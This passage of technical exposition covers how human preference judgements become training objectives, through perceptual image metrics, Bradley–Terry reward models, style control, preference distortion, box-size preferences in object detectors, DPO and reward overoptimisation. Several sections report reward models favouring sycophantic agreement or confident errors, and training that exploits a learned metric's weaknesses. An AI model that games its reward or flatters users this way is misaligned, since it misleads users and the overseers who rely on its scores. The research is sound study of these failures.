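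The same arithmetic can favour good answers. If the plain answer is also one standard deviation better in substance, and the two effects simply combine, flattery falls from 10% to about 3% at k = 10. This depends largely on whether the judges can see the difference in substance. If they overlook a confident factual error, the tone still raises the answer's rating and the error does not lower it.

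Shapira and colleagues checked the direction of the effect on questions in which the user suggests a false answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The replies that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the top-scoring reply from a larger set of candidates made agreement with the false answer more common on those questions and rarer on the rest.

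## Turning judgements into an objective function

Training requires a number for every output, including the millions that nobody will judge. Engineers can derive this number from people's preferences by adjusting an existing loss by hand, by fitting a distance between images to people's choices, or by fitting a reward model that scores outputs directly. They have less to fit when they already know more about why people prefer one output to another.

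### Adjusting a loss by hand

If people's preference has a simple, known direction, changing a term or two in the loss may be enough to capture it. An asymmetric box loss, for example, penalises a detector more for drawing a box too small than for drawing it too large by the same amount. Paulus and colleagues similarly added next-word prediction to an objective based on ROUGE.

Such a loss still takes its target from the ground truth, which limits the harm a mistaken preference can do. A detector trained on the asymmetric loss, for example, still has to find the object. Anyone can also read the formula and see what has changed. But somebody has to discover the preference, express it as a formula and decide how heavily to weight it.

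### Learning how similar two images look

Nobody has managed to write down everything that makes two pictures look alike, so Zhang, Isola and colleagues fitted a measure of similarity to people's choices (*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, 2018). They showed crowdworkers a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a photograph and two altered versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original. The alterations included blur, noise, shifts, compression and faults typical of images produced by neural networks. Workers made about 484,000 choices, taking about three seconds over each.

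The resulting measure, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), starts from a network trained for another purpose, usually recognising objects. Such a network processes an image in layers. At each position in a layer it produces a list of numbers, one for each channel, and each channel responds to a pattern such as an edge or a texture. LPIPS compares two patches x and x₀ by these numbers instead of by their pixels:

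d(x, x₀) = Σ_layers average_positions Σ_channels [w × (y − y₀)]²

Here y and y₀ are the two patches' values in a channel, rescaled so that every position's list has the same overall length, and w is the channel's weight. In the standard version, people's choices determine only the weights. AlexNet, an early object-recognition network, has 1,152 of them. A small extra network converts the distances of the two altered patches into a predicted choice, and the program adjusts the weights to fit the predictions to the recorded choices. The weights cannot be negative, because a larger difference in some feature should not make two patches count as more alike. About half of AlexNet's weights end up at zero.

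Zhang and colleagues tested each measure on deliberately damaged patches and on the output of real programs that enlarge, deblur or colourise pictures or fill in missing video frames. The table gives each measure's percentage agreement with people's choices. SSIM is the index of brightness, contrast and structure that Wang, Bovik and colleagues proposed in 2004.

| Measure | Deliberate damage | Output of real programs |
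|---|---|---|
| Squared pixel error | 68.9 | 60.3 |
| SSIM | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| AlexNet features, equal weights | 76.8 | 65.0 |
| AlexNet features, fitted weights (LPIPS) | 78.7 | 65.3 |
| Whole AlexNet retrained on the choices | 80.6 | 64.3 |
| Another person | 82.6 | 69.5 |

Another person scores well below 100% because people disagree. If four out of five people prefer one patch, a measure that picks it gets 80% credit, while a randomly chosen person gets 68% on average (0.8² + 0.2²). SSIM scores poorly partly because the test includes shifts and warps, which it wasn't designed to handle.

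On real outputs, switching from pixels to AlexNet's features raised agreement with people's choices by 4.7 points, and fitting weights to those choices added another 0.3. Retraining the whole network brought it almost level with a person on the kinds of damage it had trained on, but made it worse on real outputs than the original features. Apparently it had learned peculiarities of the deliberate damage that did not carry over. Even with hundreds of thousands of judgements, fitting a few weights on top of good features was safer than retraining the whole network.

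LPIPS responds mostly to local colour and texture, so it tends to miss differences in pose, layout or the number of objects. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) set out to capture these differences. They used an image generator to make 100,000 sets of three pictures that shared a subject, and asked people which of two pictures was more like the third. Over ten rounds, they kept only the sets on which everyone agreed. The remaining 20,019 sets, each with at least six unanimous votes, form the NIGHTS dataset.

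DreamSim joins the features of three large general-purpose vision networks and adjusts less than 1% of their parameters to lower the loss

max(0, 0.05 − (distance to rejected picture − distance to chosen picture)).

If the chosen picture is closer by 0.02, the loss is 0.03. If it is closer by 0.05 or more, the loss is zero and that set causes no adjustment to the program. This tuning raised agreement with people from 90.8% to 96.2%. The test contains only unanimous cases, so the figure is not comparable with those for LPIPS and does not apply to pictures people disagree about. In a separate test on image search, people chose DreamSim's results 36.8% of the time, compared with 28.7% for the best untuned network.

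### Weaknesses of learned distances

Two pictures of a cow statue may share a colour but not a pose, or a pose but not a background. A single measure of the distance between them depends on how much each aspect counts. For *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026), Wang, Nitzan and colleagues collected about a million judgements by asking people about one named aspect at a time. They found that even the strongest current models that handle both images and text often disagree with people about the named aspect. Their own measure takes the aspect as a written instruction and comes closer to people's judgements. *CLPIPS* (2026) addresses a related problem. When people try to recreate a picture by rewording a prompt, the standard measures agree only moderately with their rankings, so the paper proposes a personalised version of LPIPS.

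DreamSim remains useful for some purposes. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) tested whether DreamSim, LPIPS and a third measure, DISTS, rated two crops of the same texture as more similar than a crop and a generated imitation. DreamSim did so most consistently.

Improving a network's object recognition no longer reliably produces a better distance measure. Zhang and colleagues had found that networks which were better at recognising objects also tended to agree more with people about similarity (a correlation of 0.64), and concluded that "a good feature is a good feature". *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) reports the opposite for vision transformers, a newer type of network. Larger models, longer training and other changes that usually improve classification consistently reduced agreement with human perception.

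An attacker can also distort a learned distance by computing a small change to an image, and *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) notes that neither LPIPS nor DreamSim withstands such changes. Of the more robust versions, R-LPIPS is trained on attacked images, and LipSim imitates DreamSim with a network whose output cannot change faster than its input, which provably limits the effect of an attack. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine measures of image quality side by side, because they can disagree on attacked images and optimisation can exploit any one of them.

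This matters even without an attacker, because training is also a search for outputs that score well. An image network trained on LPIPS may not find the same weaknesses, since it has less freedom than an attacker who can alter each pixel of one picture. But if it does find them, a team that also uses LPIPS to evaluate the network has no way of noticing.

### Effects on a vision model's other tasks

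Training a vision network on human similarity judgements may also make it better or worse at other tasks. In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several large vision networks on NIGHTS and compared them with the originals.

The tuned networks did better in 35 of 36 comparisons on counting objects, 27 of 36 on estimating depth and 16 of 20 on outlining objects. When matching customers' snapshots of garments to shop photographs, the combined networks ranked a correct match first 23.4% of the time, up from 13.5%. But the tuned networks did worse in 35 of 42 comparisons on the standard classification of natural images. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that images that look alike can belong to different categories, so training that pulls them together makes the categories harder to separate.

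The kind of judgement also mattered. Tuning on the small patches used to train LPIPS made little difference to counting or garment matching. Tuning on THINGS, a dataset in which people pick the odd one out among concepts such as an aeroplane, an elephant and a football, worsened performance on both tasks. More training did not always help. On garment matching, the gain from NIGHTS peaked early and shrank after about 1,000 steps, though the network still outperformed the original.

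Aligning a network with people at one level of abstraction need not make it worse at another. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) tuned networks to better match people's judgements of which concepts belong together, then retested them on the small-patch choices. The changes were very small and mostly improvements. Human judgements seem to help when they involve the same features as the task, so alignment with human perception is not by itself a reason to expect a better detector or classifier.

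### Fitting a reward model

A distance needs a reference image to measure from. A request for a poem or a picture of a dragon comes with no reference, so the score has to come from the output itself. The Bradley–Terry model, which Christiano and colleagues used for their robots, obtains such scores from choices. It gives each output a positive strength s and assumes that

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B).

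Writing each strength as s = e^r and dividing top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

and rearranging gives ln(P / (1 − P)) = r_A − r_B. The difference between two scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds that the first output wins.

Suppose A wins 70 of 100 comparisons with B. If A's chance of winning each comparison is p, the probability of this result is proportional to p^70 × (1 − p)^30. The logarithm of this expression is 70 ln p + 30 ln(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.7, where its slope, 70/p − 30/(1 − p), is zero. The scores that make the result most probable therefore differ by ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Adding 10 to both scores would leave p unchanged, so only the difference between them is meaningful.

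The model also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If B also beats a third output, C, 70% of the time, A's score is 1.69 higher than C's, and A should win 84% of their comparisons. Real judgements may not match this prediction. If A and C each win half the time, no set of scores fits all three results exactly, and the fitted scores are a compromise between them.

A reward model replaces the list of scores with a network, r(request, output), that can score outputs it has never seen. Training minimises the average of

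−ln P(winner beats loser)

over all the recorded choices. A comparison in which the network puts the winner ahead by 0.85 contributes −ln 0.7 = 0.36, and one in which it puts the winner behind by 0.85 contributes −ln 0.3 = 1.20. Confident mistakes therefore have the most influence on the network. (Direct preference optimisation trains the final model on the choices without a separate reward model.)

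*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model of this kind, fitted to about 5 million votes on more than 100 image generators. The votes came from Arena, a website where people choose between the outputs of anonymous models. Ban and colleagues used the reward model as part of a larger objective to train an existing generator, FLUX.2-dev, whose Arena rating rose by 69 points.

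Arena's ratings use the Elo scale from chess, which is the Bradley–Terry model in different units:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400)).

A lead of 69 points gives 1 / (1 + 10^−0.1725) = 0.60, so people would choose the trained generator's picture about 60% of the time. The published margins of error are 14 points for the original and 13 for the trained version. If those errors are independent, the lead is between 50 and 88 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 57% to 62%. A 70% win rate would require a lead of 147 points. A gain that looks large on a leaderboard can therefore still leave the older system winning about 40% of contests. Arena's researchers took part in the work, and votes from Arena's users both trained the reward model and produced the final rating, so the result shows that those users prefer the trained generator.

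A reward model that fits the judges' votes perfectly also reproduces their errors. If judges choose a confident wrong answer over a cautious correct one 60% of the time, the best-fitting scores put the wrong answer ahead by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Testing the model on votes left out of its training would not reveal the problem, because those votes contain the same error.

A reward model can also miss things that judges do care about if those things rarely decide the votes. Ban and colleagues found that theirs largely failed to detect whether a picture contained every object in the request. It also encouraged stray garbled text, and photographic realism in pictures that were supposed to be cartoons. They went back to adjusting the objective by hand. A second model answered a checklist of questions about each picture, such as whether a requested object was present, and the share of "yes" answers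 became part of the reward. Detectors for known faults could cancel a picture's above-average preference score, but passing them added nothing to the reward, so the generator could gain little reward by learning to satisfy them.

### Correcting for length and formatting

When engineers suspect that something superficial is winning votes, they can include it in the fit. The Bradley–Terry model then becomes

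ln(odds that A wins) = r_A − r_B + b × (length of A − length of B),

and the program estimates b along with the scores. Statisticians call the added feature a covariate. Arena does this for chat models under the name style control, using the length of the answers and the amount of formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type.

In 300 hypothetical contests between models A and B, A's answer is one page longer in 200, and A wins 150 of those. In the other 100 the answers are equally long, and A wins 60. Overall A wins 70%, a log-odds lead of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, but when the answers are equally long its lead is only ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The extra page raises A's odds of winning from 1.5 to 3, so b = ln 2 = 0.69. About half of A's overall lead was associated with length. A leaderboard can rank the models by r alone, and a developer who has fitted a reward model in the same way can drop the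 length term before using the reward model for training.

The correction depends on the difference in length varying between contests. If A had always written one page more than B, these votes could not have separated A's quality from its length, and the estimate of b would have had to come from other models. The correction also assumes that an extra page has the same effect on votes for every kind of writing, although it may improve a contract and make a limerick worse.

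A harder problem is that a longer answer may deserve its extra votes. If A's extra page contains a step the user needed, subtracting the value of length takes away credit A earned. The regression cannot distinguish useful detail from padding, because both appear as the same association between length and votes. Style control estimates which model people would prefer if the answers had the same length and formatting, which is not always what a developer wants to know.

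Controlling for style removes only the effects of features that have been measured. Controlling for length would have changed little in Prolific's data, where flattery mattered more, and a person or another model would have to measure flattery before it could be controlled for. Controlling for style also doesn't teach judges to notice factual errors.

### One score for people who disagree

The fit described so far treats all judges as noisy versions of one person. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study judges whose preferences differ. Each user in their model has a private value between 0 and 1 for every answer and chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule, with β measuring how reliably the choices follow the values. A single reward model fitted to everyone's choices describes a "mythical user" who may resemble nobody. Gölz and colleagues ask how much average satisfaction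 people lose when a system serves that user.

An example based on their proof shows where the loss comes from. One fifth of users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0. The rest value A at 0 and B at 0.1. With β = 5, the first group chooses A 99% of the time and the second group chooses it 38% of the time. A wins almost exactly half of all comparisons, so the two answers get nearly equal fitted scores, even though A's average value is 0.20 and B's is 0.08. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but it moves the probability of choosing A only about four times as far from 50%, because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

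The one fifth of judges might have spotted a dangerous error in B while the others mildly prefer B's tone, but the reward model would record a tie.

Gölz and colleagues compare the average value of the best possible system with that of the system a method produces, and take the worst case over all populations. (They call this ratio distortion, a word that has a different meaning in image restoration.) If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a ratio lower than

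(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

This is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10. More reliable choosers make the problem worse because their votes show less about how strong a preference is. A person who always picks the better answer votes the same way whether it is slightly better or far better, while a noisier person picks the worse answer more often when the two are close, so the strength of the preference can be estimated from how often their choices vary.

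Ordinary RLHF can do worse than this limit by a factor of about two when β is large. Its losses can grow exponentially with β when developers also require the trained model to stay close to the original, as they usually do. Suppose judges mostly compare A and B with a third answer, C, and seldom with each other. The reward model then closely fits the comparisons with C but gets the order of A and B wrong. If the original model rarely produces C, training amounts to a choice between A and B, based on the scores that fit the judgements worst.

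Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in a vote, instead of fitting a score for each answer. It achieves the best possible guarantee. Arena's leaderboard, by contrast, fits one score per model, so by the same mathematics its top model may not be the one that gives users the most value on average. Gölz and colleagues are also concerned that Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, because the pooled scores depend on which models are compared with each other.

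These are worst cases, and results for real populations may be much better. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested this on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person and used other people's ratings to measure satisfaction. When Nash learning chose a single mixture of coffees for everybody, the best fixed mixture for the worst-served group would have given that group 28% more value, a ratio of 1.28. When the mixture could depend on which groups a person belonged to, the ratio fell to 1.08.

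That remedy suits coffee, where groups can like different things without any of them being wrong. If a question has one correct answer and groups prefer different answers, a system that gave each group its preferred answer would give some of them a wrong one.

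## A complete example: detection boxes that people prefer

Researchers at Delft University of Technology studied people's preference for larger detection boxes, from a first survey to a retrained system and a second vote. An object detector takes a photograph and returns a list of objects, each with a label, a confidence score and a rectangle drawn around it, called a box. The example is unusually easy to check because the preference has a single direction and the error can be measured in pixels.

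### Who uses the box

A guard reviewing surveillance footage or a doctor reading a scan uses detection boxes to see where to look. Other boxes go straight to another program, which might trace the object's outline or work out a person's pose, and nobody sees them.

Software can react to changes in a box that a viewer would hardly notice. For *BREPS*, Moskalenko, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) had 2,500 people draw 25,000 boxes around objects in 500 images, then gave the boxes to programs that trace the object inside a box. Developers mostly train and test these programs on tight boxes, the smallest rectangles that hold the whole object. On everyday photographs, the outlines from one version of SAM, a widely used tracing program, scored 86.9 out of 100 with tight boxes, 82.0 with boxes people drew on a computer and 79.7 with boxes they drew on a phone. Moving a box by one pixel sometimes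 changed the outline drastically. The quality of the outline was only weakly related to how closely a person's box matched the tight one.

Tight boxes are not always best for software either. In *TriCCOT*, Dorise, Bellizzi and colleagues (2026) built a detector to run on board satellites, with a second network that names the object inside each box. They enlarge the boxes before passing them to the second network because a tight crop leaves out the surroundings and may cut off part of the object. When a program will use the boxes, the team can find the best size by measuring how well that program performs.

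### How detectors are scored

The standard measure of a predicted box's accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Suppose an object's true box is 100 by 100 pixels, and the predicted box is a square with the same centre.

| Area of predicted box | Length of its sides | Effect at each edge | IoU |
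|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true area | 71 pixels | Cuts off 15 pixels | 5,000 / 10,000 = 0.50 |
| 1.5 times the true area | 122 pixels | Adds 11 pixels | 10,000 / 15,000 = 0.67 |
| Twice the true area | 141 pixels | Adds 21 pixels | 10,000 / 20,000 = 0.50 |

Enlarging the box's area by a factor of k and shrinking it by the same factor both give an IoU of 1/k. The metric therefore gives the same score to a box that shows a whole dog with some grass around it and a box that cuts off the dog's ears and tail.

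Average precision (AP) builds on IoU to score a whole detector. The evaluator fixes a threshold, such as an IoU of 0.5, and counts a detection as correct if its label is right and its overlap reaches the threshold. The evaluator then goes through the detections from most to least confident, recording precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Suppose the photographs contain two dogs and the detector's three boxes, in order of confidence, are right, wrong and right. Precision is 1 when the first dog is found and 2/3 when the second is, so AP is about 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.83. If the last box has an IoU of only 0.67 with its dog, raising the threshold to 0.70 makes it count as wrong, and AP falls to 0.50. The figure usually reported is AP averaged over ten thresholds,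 from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and multiplied by 100.

The ground-truth boxes are themselves drawn by people. *Can We Trust Bounding Box Annotations for Object Detection?* (Murrugarra-Llerena, Kirsten and Jung, 2022) found that bias and noise in people's annotations affect AP, particularly for small objects and strict thresholds. *RAWDet-7* (2026), a detection dataset, redrew the boxes on existing images and showed the old and new versions side by side to 53 people, who preferred the new ones in 1,002 of 1,325 comparisons. A few participants said they had to zoom in a lot to tell which was better. Ground truth is therefore accurate to within a few pixels at best, which matters a lot for small objects. Shifting a box sideways by one pixel lowers its IoU to 0.82 if it is a 10-pixel square, but only to 0.98 if it is a 100-pixel square.

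### People prefer the larger of two equal errors

*Humans disagree with the IoU for measuring object detector localization error* (Strafforello, Rajasekar et al., 2022) tested whether people regard boxes with equal IoU as equally good. The researchers made the boxes without a detector, by shrinking or enlarging the true boxes from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, to an IoU of exactly 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. More than 70 people took the survey, most of them the researchers' colleagues and peers. In one part, each participant saw a small and a large box with the same IoU and could choose either or say that size didn't matter.

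At 0.9, people mostly had no preference, which makes sense because for the 100-pixel object the two boxes differ from the true one by less than three pixels at each edge. At 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, they preferred the large box for every object size, and the small box was always the least popular answer. The smaller the object, the less often people chose the small box.

In another part of the study, participants saw one box at a time and accepted or rejected it. Most accepted the large box even at an IoU of 0.3, where it was more than three times the size of the true box and would count as a miss at every standard threshold. They clearly accepted small boxes at an IoU of 0.5, which pass the lowest threshold, only when the object was large. Strafforello and colleagues also shifted boxes to one side while keeping the IoU at 0.5. For objects with a front and a back, people preferred the box that covered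 the front. They seem to want the box to contain the part by which they recognise the object, but IoU doesn't depend on which part the box covers.

IoU is still a reasonable guide in general. In *Rethinking Intersection Over Union for Small Object Detection in Few-Shot Regime*, Le Jeune and Mokraoui (2023) asked 75 people to rate boxes on aerial photographs from 1 to 5, with the true box visible for comparison. The ratings followed IoU fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.674, but people were more lenient with small objects. At an average IoU of about 0.5, boxes around small objects got 3.4 and boxes around large ones got 2.8. An adjusted version of IoU that penalises errors on small objects less raised the correlation slightly, to 0.701.

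They also used the adjusted measure as a training loss. Because small objects were hard to detect, detectors learned best with the adjustment reversed, which made the loss stricter than IoU on those objects. So the formula that best predicted people's ratings was different from the one that worked best as an objective function.

### Preferred boxes with an AP near zero

Strafforello and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Object Detector Bounding Boxes with Human Preference*, repeated the test with the output of working detectors, whose errors are messier than those of a deliberately scaled true box. They first found that these detectors draw boxes that are too large about as often as boxes that are too small. Then they rescaled the predicted boxes and asked 123 people which box best identified the object. People preferred boxes enlarged by a factor of 1.5 or 2 to the originals. For Faster R-CNN,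 a widely used detector, enlarging the boxes by 1.5 cut AP from 36.7 to 5.5, and enlarging them by 2 cut it to 0.0.

The detector still finds the same objects when its AP falls to zero, because rescaling a box changes neither its label nor its confidence. The whole fall comes from boxes that no longer reach the overlap thresholds. If a flawless detector's boxes grew to 1.5 times their area, each would have an IoU of 0.67 and pass four of the ten thresholds (0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65), for an AP of 40 instead of 100. At twice the area, each box would have an IoU of 0.50 and pass only the first threshold, for an AP of 10. Reducing Faster R-CNN's AP of 36.7 in the same proportions gives about 15 and 4.

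The reported scores are lower still, partly because about half of a real detector's boxes are too large to begin with. But the other half are too small, and many of those should still have an IoU above 0.5 after their area is doubled, so a score of 0.0 is hard to explain that way. That score would make more sense if the factor multiplied the width and the height separately. A factor of 2 would then quadruple the area and give a perfect box an IoU of 0.25, and a factor of 1.5 would give it 0.44, so only boxes that started out too small could pass any threshold. On either reading, the drop in AP reflects the size of the boxes and doesn't measure how many objects the detector found.

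### A loss that favours larger boxes

The team built the preference for larger boxes into the loss by hand. Detectors commonly learn the position and size of a box with a loss called smooth L1. If d is the true size minus the predicted size, in the units that the detector uses internally, the usual form is

s(d) = d²/2 if |d| < 1, and |d| − 1/2 otherwise.

Small errors are squared, and larger ones count in proportion to their size. Errors in either direction cost the same. The asymmetric version multiplies the loss by a number α when the box is too small:

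loss(d) = α × s(d) if d > 0 (box too small), and s(d) if d ≤ 0 (box too large).

With α = 10, the penalty for a box that is too narrow is ten times the penalty for one that is too wide by the same amount.

A detector can't eliminate the error altogether, because it is often unsure where an object ends, for example when a cat's tail disappears into shadow. It has to pick one width from a range of plausible ones. Let F be the probability that the true width is below the one it picks, and suppose that it considers picking a slightly larger width. In the linear part of the loss, each extra unit of width saves α if the box was too small, which has probability 1 − F, and costs 1 if it was already too large, which has probability F. Widening the box pays off until the two balance:

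α × (1 − F) = F, so F = α / (α + 1).

The best prediction is therefore a quantile, the width that exceeds the true one a fixed share of the time. With the ordinary loss (α = 1), F is 1/2 and the best prediction is the median, which fits the finding that ordinary detectors draw boxes too large about as often as too small. With α = 10, F is 10/11, or 91%, and with α = 100 it is 99%.

After the team fine-tuned detectors on the asymmetric loss, 80% to 90% of the boxes were larger than the true ones. The squared part of the loss helps to explain why this is a little below 91%. It penalises slight errors very little in either direction, which makes the best prediction less extreme. If the plausible widths follow a bell curve and every error falls in the squared part, α = 10 gives a box that is too large 82% of the time. The real loss mixes the two parts. The match would be approximate anyway, because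 the derivation treats one dimension at a time and the detector never minimises its loss perfectly.

The derivation also shows that the added margin depends on how clear an object's edges are. If the edges are sharp, the plausible widths are nearly the same, so the 91% quantile is barely larger than the median. If they are unclear, the quantile is much larger than the median. A trained detector should therefore add most of its margin where its predictions are uncertain, whereas a fixed scaling factor enlarges every box by the same proportion.

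### The second vote

Strafforello and colleagues then asked people to choose among four versions of the boxes.

| Boxes | Average enlargement | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric loss, α = 10 | about 1.21 | 37.1% |
| Original detector | none | 27.4% |
| Asymmetric loss, α = 100 | about 1.41 | 21.2% |
| Original detector, fixed scaling | 1.5 | 14.2% |

The moderately enlarged boxes got the most votes, but well under half of the total. Among people who chose either those or the original boxes, 58% chose the enlarged ones. The preference is real but mild, and a product that switched to the new boxes would still displease many of its users.

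The original boxes also beat the fixed enlargement by nearly two to one, although people in the earlier test had liked boxes enlarged by 1.5. This is probably because the two tests offered different choices. Someone who finds the original box too tight will accept a very large one if the alternatives are worse, but will choose a slightly enlarged one if it is available. The first survey showed that people prefer larger boxes, but not how much larger. A team that multiplied every box by 1.5 on that basis would have chosen the least popular of the four options. Raising α in the loss from 10 to 100 went too far in the same way.

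It is less clear that training is a better method than simple scaling. The winning boxes adapted to each object, but they were also smaller on average than the fixed ones, so a fixed factor of about 1.2 would have been a fairer comparison. The closest match in size is between α = 100, at 1.41, and the fixed scaling, at 1.5. In that comparison, people preferred the trained boxes by 21.2% to 14.2%. This suggests that adapting the margin to the object helps, though the remaining difference in size may explain part of the gap.

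### Whether larger boxes help anyone

Both surveys measured human approval. Even in 2024, when the question was which box best identifies the object, participants judged boxes around an object they had already found. Nobody measured whether the larger box would have helped them find it faster or make fewer mistakes. As with the realistic military displays, people's preference for the larger box is not enough to show that it would.

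Two members of the Delft team and another researcher there came closest to an answer with a counting task. In *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?*, de Witte, Strafforello and van Gemert (2024) asked crowdworkers to count the sea creatures in 30 aquarium photographs. About 36 people saw each kind of marking. Participants also rated how much they trusted the system that had made the marks, on a scale up to 100.

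| Marking | Average counting error | Average time per image | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 18.6 seconds | – |
| Accurate boxes | 1.5 | 17.0 seconds | 63.7 |
| Boxes shifted to an IoU of 0.5 | 1.3 | 29.7 seconds | 62.5 |
| Accurate centre dots | 0.7 | 15.8 seconds | 57.7 |
| Half of the boxes missing | 2.2 | 17.9 seconds | 23.9 |
| Twice as many boxes, half of them false | 2.5 | 21.9 seconds | 28.8 |

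Shifting the boxes did not make the counts significantly worse or reduce trust, but it added more than 12 seconds per image. A survey of trust, or a test that recorded only the answers, would not have revealed this delay. Missing and false boxes did far more harm than misplaced ones, so a team that wants to help people count should first work on finding the right objects.

People who saw dots made about half as many errors as those who saw accurate boxes, even though each dot was 9 pixels across and would have had an IoU close to zero if scored as a box. De Witte and colleagues point out that neighbouring boxes overlap and form new rectangles, which people may count by mistake. Larger boxes would overlap more. The experiment did not test this because it kept box size constant, but the overlap is a reason to expect that the boxes people prefer around a single dog could make the objects in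 a crowded scene harder to count.

The larger box could work better for other tasks. For example, a tight outline may hide the edge of a crack that an inspector has to judge, and a margin would leave it visible. The missing experiment would give people tight and enlarged boxes for the same task, and record their errors and times as well as which boxes they prefer.

### Retraining the detector or enlarging the drawing

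A developer who wants larger boxes on the screen can have the program that draws them add a margin, while the detector still produces tight boxes. The same detection can then serve both a viewer and a segmentation program, AP remains comparable with that of other detectors, and a designer can change the margin after a new survey without retraining. A detector retrained on the asymmetric loss outputs the enlarged box itself, so every program that uses its coordinates gets the larger box.

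A fixed margin doesn't account for where the detector tends to go wrong. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for attaching guarantees to a trained model's output, partly does. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023), a paper on detecting railway signals, adds a "safety" margin around each box, just wide enough to capture the whole true box at a chosen rate. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to the detector's confidence threshold and labels.

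In the simplest version of the method, the developer runs the detector on labelled objects it was not trained on and finds the smallest margin that keeps failures rare enough. With 999 such objects and a permitted failure rate of 10%, the margin must leave at most 99 objects sticking out of their boxes. The limit is 99 because the method counts the next, unseen object as a failure, and (99 + 1) / 1,000 is exactly 10%. The failure rate is guaranteed only on average, and only if new images come from the same source as those used to choose the margin.

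This margin is also a quantile, but it is taken over the errors on all the held-out objects together, while the asymmetric loss learns a separate quantile for each object. Dorise and colleagues narrow this difference by calculating a separate correction for each of the four edges, which also corrects for a detector that tends to place its boxes too far to one side. Andéol and colleagues note that a detector's uncertainty estimates could also narrow it, by making the margin wide where uncertainty is high and leaving boxes with low uncertainty almost unchanged.

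A conformal margin guarantees that the box contains the object, except at a permitted failure rate, but not that people will like the box. Developers could set that rate by a vote, just as the Delft team compared values of α. Enlarging only the drawn box is safer than retraining, because it can be undone, unless a test shows that retrained boxes help people more than a margin of the same average size.

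## Training on the fitted objective, and when to stop

The Delft team could train directly on its asymmetric loss because every photograph came with a true box. A reward model only scores existing outputs and doesn't supply a correct answer to train towards. Developers therefore have the system produce outputs, score them, and make the high-scoring ones more common. They can't rely on the reward to decide when to stop, because it usually keeps rising after the outputs have started to get worse.

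### Three ways to use the judgements

The simplest method is best-of-n selection. The model produces n answers to a request, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The model's parameters don't change, so a team can switch the method off at any time, but every answer takes about n times as much computation to produce.

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, by adjusting its parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Without a restraint, the model can drift towards outputs unlike anything the judges compared, where the reward model's scores are little better than guesses. Engineers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

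objective = average reward − (1/k) × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(new probability / original probability) over the new model's outputs. If the original model had many equally likely answers, and the new one drops half of them and gives the rest twice as often, every ratio is 2 and the drift is ln 2 = 0.69. The ideal solution is the formula that Shapira and colleagues used, in which training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(k × reward). A larger k means a weaker drift penalty.

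Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the same formula backwards. If the ideal model's probabilities follow from the rewards, the rewards also follow from the probabilities:

reward = (1/k) × ln(new probability / original probability) + a constant for each request.

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels. The training program can then minimise −ln P(winner beats loser) over the recorded choices, as it would when fitting a reward model, but it adjusts the final model itself. This method requires no separate reward model, and the final model doesn't have to generate anything during training.

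### Finding the peak

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen that too much training made summaries worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the shape of the decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their GPT-3 models are now outdated, but later researchers still test their results against the paper's curves.

Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons. The team fitted smaller reward models to those labels, optimised against the small models, and used the large one to see whether the outputs had really improved. With d as the square root of the drift, the improvement followed

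best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d).

Here α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce them. For best-of-n, the drift depends only on the number of candidates, n: KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This example uses α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen for easy arithmetic. The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = α/(2β) = 2. The table gives the true improvement in standard deviations of quality.

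| Candidates (n) | Drift (KL) | d | True improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
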